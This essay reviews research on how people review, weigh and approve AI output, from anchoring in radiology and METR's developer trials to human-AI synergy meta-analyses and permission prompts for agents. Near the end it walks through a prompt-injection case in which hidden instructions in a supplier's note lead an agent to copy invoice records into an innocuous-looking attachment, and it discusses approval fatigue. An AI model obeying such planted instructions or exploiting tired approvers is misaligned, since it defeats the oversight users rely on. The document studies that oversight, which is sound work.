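Someone who reconciles a statement by hand works from the records to an explanation, whereas an editor starts with the explanation. If the draft gives a late delivery as the reason for the 900-euro gap, the clerk may look for one, find one of about the right size and move on, even though it belonged to a different order and the real cause was a credit note. The clerk might have found the credit note first by working from the records. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little, partly because they look for evidence that fits it and stop when they find some.

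An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), shows how strongly a suggestion can affect judgment. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked on a standard scale. They also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for 12 of the images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

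These figures compare good advice with bad advice and include no baseline without advice, so part of the gap comes from the good advice helping. Even so, very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers planted the advice, so the result doesn't depend on how good any model was at the time.

The effect may have little to do with machines, since a ready-made answer seems able to mislead people whoever they think it came from. In another experiment, Gaube and colleagues labelled some advice as coming from an AI, though people had written all of it. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. Researchers still disagree about the label's effect, and in at least one study people penalised a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same rate of errors.

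Good writing makes errors in a draft harder to catch. Readers often treat a muddled argument as a sign that the writer has misunderstood something, which is reasonable with human writers, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants. The researchers gave about half of them tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing a new shoe for a neglected market. The other half got a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems perform, reports the main results. On the suitable tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On the unsuitable one, they were 19 percentage points less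 likely to be right.

The 19-point difference is an average across the two groups that used GPT-4. Without AI, 84% of consultants recommended the right strategy. About 71% did with GPT-4, and about 60% did with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to use it. The group with the overview also finished fastest, in around 26 minutes instead of 38. Perhaps the overview made them more willing to trust the model, though the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups is only weakly significant.

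Graders who did not know the right answer then scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how clear and persuasive it was. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 when written without AI and roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher when written with it. So the next reader, perhaps a manager with less time than the consultant, would have found the errors more convincing.

This was a single problem, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models may well solve it. But they have limits too, and a consultant who gives them a task beyond those limits will usually get an answer written just as confidently.

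The editor may also skim, which is sensible in Lijo's analysis as long as the editor has a fair idea of how often the AI is wrong and how much damage an error would do. Older research on automation describes the same habit. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that complacency arises partly because people look less at whatever a machine is already handling.

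Problems arise when the editor misjudges how much checking a draft needs. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which some recruiters screened résumés with a high-quality AI and others with one the researchers had deliberately made worse. Those with the better AI read the résumés less carefully and made poorer judgements. They seem to have relaxed more than the AI's quality justified.

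*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, supports this. It collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically. The second group used that thinking to verify the AI's responses, refine them and fit them into their work, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

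It's hard to know how worried to be about this. People may be more confident in the AI on easy tasks, where it is reliable and they are right to think less. The survey also relies on people's own reports of how hard they thought. It would be more alarming if the same people had accepted many wrong answers, but this kind of survey can't show whether they did.

### What careful editing did for programmers

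The programmers in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, were about as careful as editors get. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are also old models by now.

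When AI was allowed, tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and at the end of the study they still believed it had saved 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions they received in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it. Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and spent some of that time instead prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. The recordings show effort moving from gathering information towards checking it, without relying on anybody's memory.

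Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the developers' time. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that share is about 11 minutes, so the AI would still have slowed them down by about eight minutes if review had taken no time. The figure comes from only 44 tasks, and it may leave out some checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately. Still, it suggests that review explains only part of the slowdown. Developers also lost time to failed attempts. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI.

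The developers tended to lose more time on the kinds of tasks they knew best. This makes some sense, since they had the least to gain from a draft on those tasks and would notice the most problems with it. The gap between how long they thought the work took and how long it actually took is the result I find hardest to explain away, and it matters for every editor.

Editors decide whether to use AI, and how long to spend on its drafts, partly by how much time they think it saves. These developers were wrong about whether it saved or added time, even after many hours of practice.

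In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, they took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, but it went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second.

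METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

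The first trial had some of the same problems. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate the effect on these developers' work as a whole, even with the tools of early 2025. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The 9% of time spent on review was also measured with the older tools, and someone who leaves an agent to work alone for an hour probably divides their time quite differently.

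### When people give the AI too little weight

Radiologists in another experiment had access to an AI that was better than most of them, but it didn't help them on average. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, not a language model, and it had no access to the clinical history.

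Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgement of five specialists as the standard. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' average accuracy improved significantly when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

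Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, so a 25% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 3:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

The AI factor is the amount by which the AI's prediction multiplies the odds of disease. An ideal reader would have weights b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to the evidence they have already seen. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own judgement (b was smaller than d), and they treated its prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

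Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, puts the odds of disease at 1 to 3, and would order a follow-up at 1 to 2 or higher. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would triple the odds. But the prediction is mostly based on the same shadow, so it should raise the radiologist's odds by only a fifth. That takes the chance of disease from 25% to about 29%, so the radiologist still shouldn't order a follow-up.

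Suppose the radiologist treats the AI as an independent second opinion but gives it half weight, with b at 0.5 and d at 1. This multiplies the odds of disease by the square root of three, or about 1.73, and brings the chance of disease to about 37%. The radiologist orders a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify. They gave the AI too little weight and still made a worse decision than they would have made without it.

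Agarwal and colleagues show that a reader whose only mistake is to underweight the AI's predictions still does better with them than without them. When the predictions do make decisions worse, it is because the reader counts the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where an informative AI signal can make decisions worse if people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

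Underweighting also occurs outside radiology and with AI other than image classifiers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people also held on to their first assessments, although the AI was often more accurate. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which physicians diagnosing cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many of the physicians who used GPT-4 must have had a better answer available than the one they gave.

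In the two radiology experiments, radiologists followed the AI too readily on mammograms and not readily enough on chest X-rays. Differences in the set-ups could explain some of this. The mammogram readers saw a definite category, which the researchers had sometimes falsified, while the chest readers saw real probabilities and had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand. But both results could also arise because readers who can't tell good advice from bad tend to partly follow all of it, and so rely too much on bad advice and too little on good advice.

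### Explanations and answering first

If that is the weakness, the most useful explanation helps the reader tell the two apart. Suppose the AI attributes the 900-euro gap to a particular credit note and gives its number and date. The clerk can check in a minute whether that note exists. If the AI instead says that the gap reflects normal timing differences between the two sets of books, the clerk has more to read but nothing to look up. That kind of explanation may only make the draft more persuasive, as GPT-4 made the consultants' wrong recommendations more persuasive. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes a related point that reviewers of AI-written code can look ineffective when the real problem is that the interface hid the evidence they needed.

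Margondai and colleagues recently reported three studies on this, which combined simulations with data from 557 people who make decisions in organisations. Making the AI more transparent brought people's trust closer to what it deserved, and also affected how much control they felt they had over their own decisions. People who were very open to new experience benefited, while extraverts were worse off. The result is encouraging, but it rests partly on simulation, and people whose trust is better judged overall may still miss the particular draft that is wrong.

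A different approach, **cognitive forcing**, makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to keep them from anchoring on the AI's answer. If the two answers differ, they at least know there is something to look into.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's suits tasks with a quick answer, such as rating an image. A clerk who had to finish the reconciliation before opening the AI's draft would save no time by using the AI. For longer work like this, the clerk could do a small part first, for example by explaining the three largest differences before reading the AI's explanations of them. That would protect only those three entries from anchoring, though an error in one of them would be a good reason to read the rest more carefully.

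One part of the chest X-ray experiment came close to this procedure. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists assess 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. They pooled these results with those of 33 radiologists who had read every case both ways in separate sessions. In the pooled results, the AI still made radiologists less accurate in cases where, without it, they had been confident that a condition was absent. So answering first doesn't seem to have protected them. But this is weak evidence against forcing, because the experiment was not designed to compare answering first with seeing the AI's prediction straight away, and reading a case twice may have its own effects.

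Forcing could also increase under-reliance, because people who already give too much weight to their first assessment may defend it harder once they have written it down. Forcing therefore looks more promising where people follow bad advice too readily, as the mammogram readers did, than where the AI is usually better than they are and they rely on it too little.

An organisation can find out which problem it has. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work that people review and measuring how many they catch. The accounts office could add ten wrong reconciliations to a month's drafts, but it should also add ten correct ones that look odd. If it plants only errors, a clerk who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

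## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

An office can plant errors to measure how many mistakes a clerk catches. To find out whether the clerk's check improves the results, it has to compare the clerk alone, the AI alone, and the two together, because the AI might do just as well or better without the check.

A person working with AI achieves **augmentation** if they do better than the person alone, and **synergy** if they do better than the better of the two alone. Suppose the accounts office has 100 doubtful invoices and must decide whether to pay or hold each one. The clerk alone decides 80 correctly and the AI alone decides 90 correctly. If the clerk gets 85 right with the AI's advice, that is augmentation without synergy, because the office would have got 90 right by following the AI every time.

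When the AI is the stronger partner, augmentation is an easy test to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a person could pass it by accepting everything the AI suggests, which raises the question of why the person is there. There can be good legal or ethical reasons. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, it is useful to know whether AI improves doctors' diagnoses. But an office deciding whether to keep paying people to check an AI's work needs to know whether there is synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

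### Two meta-analyses, before and after generative AI

Experiments in this field score people in many ways, so researchers who pool the results use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If the typical spread on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a difference of about 6.4 points.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

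| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two. The intervals overlap, so the update doesn't show that synergy has become rarer. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments from the 54 that tested AI alone, the gap shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant.

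Comparing a team with the better of its two members is slightly biased against the team. If a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scored higher in a given experiment was probably a little lucky, and the team has to beat that lucky score. This could explain a small shortfall when the two are about equally good, but probably not the large ones when one is much better than the other.

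In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to listen to the AI.

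The 2024 analysis also gave some reason to expect better results from generative AI. Human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but seemed to do better when writing or designing something (g = 0.19). That gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Two years later, teams using generative AI have not outperformed the better of the two on average, though the technology can do far more than the earlier systems.

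Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments where the person and the AI divided the labour. This plausibly helps because neither is second-guessing the other and each can do the part they are better at, as when the AI matches invoices to orders while the clerk phones suppliers about missing ones. But only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to conclude much from.

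The newer finding is also tentative. Experiments with divided labour may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the task or the participants' skill. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some would look important by chance. The update also links AI explanations to more augmentation, whereas the 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference.

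About 93% of the variation among the results in the update reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones.

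The update is itself a large piece of AI work that few people have checked. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company audited another 30. The auditing model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, as many as 10% of all the papers could still contain errors even if a sample of 30 has none. A conventional review in 2024 found similar results, which is some reassurance.

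### The ceiling on a team that picks an answer

A clerk who can only choose between their own answer and the AI's will be wrong whenever both answers are wrong. How often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap. If the clerk's error rate is e₁, the AI's is e₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The correlation is zero if the AI is as likely to err on invoices the clerk gets wrong as on those the clerk gets right, and it rises as they make more mistakes on the same invoices. With error rates of 20% and 10%, e₁e₂ is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. They are both wrong on the same invoice 2% of the time if their errors are independent, and 8% if the correlation is 0.5. The table shows what happens to the 100 doubtful invoices.

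| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the clerk right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |

The AI alone gets 90 invoices right. A clerk who always knew whether to trust its answer or their own would get 98 right with independent errors, but only 92 with the correlated ones. If the correlation reached two thirds, the clerk would be wrong on every invoice the AI got wrong, so even perfect judgement about which answer to trust couldn't improve on the AI.

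Real clerks don't always know whether to trust the AI's answer or their own. When a clerk overrules the AI on a yes-or-no question, the clerk either fixes an error or creates one. So the pair beats the AI only if the clerk is right in more than half of those cases. An office that eventually learns the correct answers could count how often the clerk was right to overrule the AI.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how people settle such disagreements in ten datasets covering medical diagnosis, deepfakes, online reviews and other topics. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. If the clerk did the same, and the clerk's errors were independent of the AI's, the clerk would overrule the AI about 18 times and be right about six of those times,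 for a total of 84.5 correct decisions. To match the AI while still keeping correct answers 80% of the time, the clerk would have to adopt the AI's answer in 64% of the disagreements where it is right.

The bird and hotel experiments show how much this judgement can vary. Assuming people's errors were independent of the AI's, the accuracy ceilings were about 95% for birds and 88% for hotel reviews. People came close to the ceiling with the birds, at 90%, but reached only 69% with the reviews, less than the 73% they would have got by believing the AI every time.

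Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a stricter limit, a level of correlation above which a team can't beat its better member. Their theorem covers teams that use each partner's confidence to combine existing answers, but not discussion that produces a new answer. Its simple form also assumes that both partners are equally accurate and do little better than guessing, and that their confidence follows a particular statistical model.

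Even under those assumptions, the algebra is wrong. For two partners with accuracy a, the formula for the threshold simplifies to a²/(1 − a), but Guo and colleagues give it as roughly a. The two agree at 50% accuracy, but at 80% the formula gives 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation. Another of their formulas implies that two people who guess at random could be right 75% of the time together. The threshold is therefore not a sound test of whether a team can work. The formula above for how often both partners are wrong, which also appears in their proof, is standard and doesn't depend on the threshold.

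### Physicians and language models

In the physician study from the previous section, a well-known case of a team falling short of the AI, GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues, who published the study in 2024, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8) between physicians with GPT-4 and those with only their usual reference sources, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

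Part of GPT-4's lead may come from the scoring, which gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as for naming the right one. A language model will fill in those lists more fully than a physician who has an hour. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

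Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring scheme and tried to improve how clinicians and the AI worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the clinician's, point out where they differed and comment on both. Seventy clinicians took part, and a team member showed them how to paste in the whole case. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI.

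This is clear augmentation, which the earlier trial had not found. But the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), so there was still no sign of synergy. The differences between the AI and the clinicians who used it were not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion drew on the answers that clinicians had pasted in. An AI that does this is more likely to repeat the clinician's mistakes, which lowers the best result the pair can achieve.

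*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 percentage points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

A newer model can leave physicians very little to add. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases with and without Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model alone got 36 right. Without help, most of the senior physicians were right in 23 cases, all of which the model also got right, so choosing between their answer and the model's could at best match the model. With the model's help, most of them were right in 33 cases. The model had missed one of these, so people can sometimes use an AI's output to reach an answer that neither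 had before. But most of them still missed four diagnoses that the model had made, so they did worse with its help than the model did alone.

Synergy does sometimes appear in trials like these. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students were right 77.5% of the time with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4% without it. When they used the model, they also did better than it did alone. But the trial used only three cases, all with unusually characteristic symptoms. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled clinical trials in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, they could combine only two studies of diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with both a very large benefit and serious harm.

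### Teams that beat both members

The physicians in these trials had to decide how to use the AI's opinion. Another way to combine people and AI is to collect their answers separately and use a fixed rule to choose among them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, with 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 sets of diagnoses from physicians. They asked five language models for ranked lists of diagnoses and combined these with the physicians' lists by a weighted vote, in which a diagnosis scored more if it was higher on a list or came from a more accurate source.

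Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved the results of every model. The model with the fewest misses left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% of those. The model and the physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of all cases, compared with about 17% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was therefore roughly 0.3, low enough that the pair could do considerably better than the model alone.

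The vote also worked because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes, so wrong answers were spread over many diagnoses while correct ones accumulated votes. Models agreed with one another more often, especially when they were wrong. A second model may therefore be a less useful check than a physician, even if the model is more accurate. The study used models from around 2024 and simulated the groups from answers people had already given. Its cases were chosen partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in real clinics.

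Berger and colleagues tested a simpler rule on their ten datasets. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In every dataset, this beat giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly.

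The rule did worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people often made the same mistake independently. If the accounts office used this rule and a second clerk behaved the same way, it would get about 88.5 of the 100 invoices right, which is better than 84.5 but still short of the AI's 90. The second clerk would also have to look at 26 invoices. In the real datasets, the rule narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI, and increased their lead where they already did better.

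People advised by an AI have also beaten that AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game in which they ordered stock for a shop to maximise profit. Demand could shift without warning, and some deliveries never arrived. On a scale where higher is better, a language model with access to a standard ordering formula scored 0.482 alone. People who saw its recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534. People who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466.

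This is a kind of synergy, though nobody played without computer advice. People helped most when the model got the situation wrong, for example when it did not detect a lost order. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, because people could see in the delivery record what the model had missed and knew what to do about it.

Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the product they were ordering, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. An average like this can't show that by itself, because weak players might improve by copying the model while strong players ignored it. The estimate comes from comparing the scores of people with and without the model's help. Suppose the model scores 50, and 70% of people with its help score above 50, but only 30% of people without it do. Then at least 40% of people must do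 better with the model than either they or the model would do alone.

### From short tasks to hours of supervision

The same experiment included an arrangement closer to supervising an agent. The model placed the orders itself, and every four rounds the person could give it strategic guidance. This scored 0.464, no better than leaving the model alone. The people could presumably still recognise a lost delivery, but they had fewer chances to act on it and had to express any correction as a general instruction. The experiment used only one game with three products, and better guidance might have worked. Still, a person who improves an AI's work by deciding every case may not improve it by stepping in occasionally.

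Most of the experiments behind the averages resemble supervision even less. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Someone who supervises an agent for hours sees only some of its decisions, and may see them after other work depends on them. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, which may include some of the most useful work people do with agents.

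Small differences on short tasks can become large ones over a long job. In a job of 20 steps where one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish correctly about 12% of the time. A supervisor who raised the accuracy of each step to 92% would increase the job's success rate to about 19%, while one who lowered it to 84.5% would reduce the success rate to about 3%. Real agents can often go back and fix mistakes, and a supervisor might catch an early error later on, so the effect could be much smaller. Measuring it would require experiments that follow whole jobs.

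Those experiments should also count the supervisor's time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that the usual test of synergy measures neither the size of the gain nor the effort behind it. Suppose the clerk reads all 100 doubtful invoices, at three minutes each, and raises the number of correct decisions from the AI's 90 to the ceiling of 92. That is synergy, but the clerk spends five hours preventing two errors. Unless each error would waste more than two and a half hours, the office would do better to let the AI decide without review.

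## The approver, who permits actions one by one

Letting an AI decide without review is riskier when it can also act on its decisions, for example by paying an invoice or deleting a file. Many agent products therefore ask a person for permission first. The approver has to judge an action before it happens, often from a line or two of description.

### From the plan to the result

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to reconcile the month's supplier invoices and email the totals to the company's auditor. The agent may first propose a plan, which the clerk can accept, change or reject. It then carries out the plan with its tools. Before each action, the product checks its settings, which might let the agent read any file, forbid it from deleting files, and require permission to send emails. If the action needs permission, the agent waits while the clerk reads a prompt and allows the action,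 refuses it, or allows every action of that kind from then on. The product adds each step to a record, often called a *trace*, and the clerk sees the result at the end.

Products differ in how much they show a person for approval. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) grades coding agents partly by what the human still approves, which may be each set of code changes, each risky command, or only the finished program. Amazon's agent platform gives the person the option to change an action's details before it goes ahead, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A clerk with that option could correct the amount of a payment instead of refusing it.

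Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks any that look dangerous. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

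Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command that copies a password file to another computer may leave no trace in the finished program.

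### How a safe step can complete a wrong plan

Suppose the clerk told the agent to send the auditor only summary totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. It then asks to email report.csv to the auditor. The clerk has approved emails to this auditor before, the file name looks normal, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that an otherwise permitted action can break the user's instructions because of what the agent did earlier.

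The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the agent has misread which month it should reconcile, every request to open a file or match an order may be harmless, but the totals will still be wrong. An approver who reviews the plan in advance can catch the mistake only if the plan mentions the month.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much an approver needs to see. They divided 80 volunteers among four screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

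| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

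The last screen stated the combined effect in plain words, for example that the agent had built the attachment from invoice records and was about to send it to the auditor. People may have caught more unsafe requests with this screen than with the full log, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points and the true difference could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

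More information also takes longer to read and leads people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose two of the office's 400 monthly payment requests are unsafe. If the clerk performed like these volunteers, replacing the short description with the full log would stop 0.45 more unsafe payments a month, but it would also add about 149 minutes of reading and lead the clerk to refuse about 17 more legitimate payments. If each needless refusal took ten minutes to sort out, the log would save time overall only if an unsafe payment wasted more than about 700 minutes. A successful fraud would probably waste that much, but many ordinary mistakes wouldn't.

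The clerk would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests than the volunteers did. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, so they had more reason to stay suspicious than the clerk, who sees two unsafe requests in 400.

Some approval prompts are nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled people's files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them.

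### Approval fatigue

**Approval fatigue** is the decline in scrutiny as permission requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two reviewers. One gets five requests a day and can read them all. The other gets five hundred, is likely to be clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless request, and will miss a malicious action late in the day.

Approval fatigue comes from repetition, whereas ordinary tiredness builds up over hours of any kind of work and goes away with rest. Even a well-rested clerk can have approval fatigue if the day's first prompt looks just like yesterday's last 300. Approval fatigue also differs from justified trust. A clerk who has watched an agent open the right files a thousand times has good reason to stop reading requests to open files, but a clerk with approval fatigue may also miss a request to change a supplier's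 bank account.

The approval rate can't show whether people read the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. If five requests in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests, and someone who approved them without reading would approve 100%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, which is a different decision from whether a command is safe.

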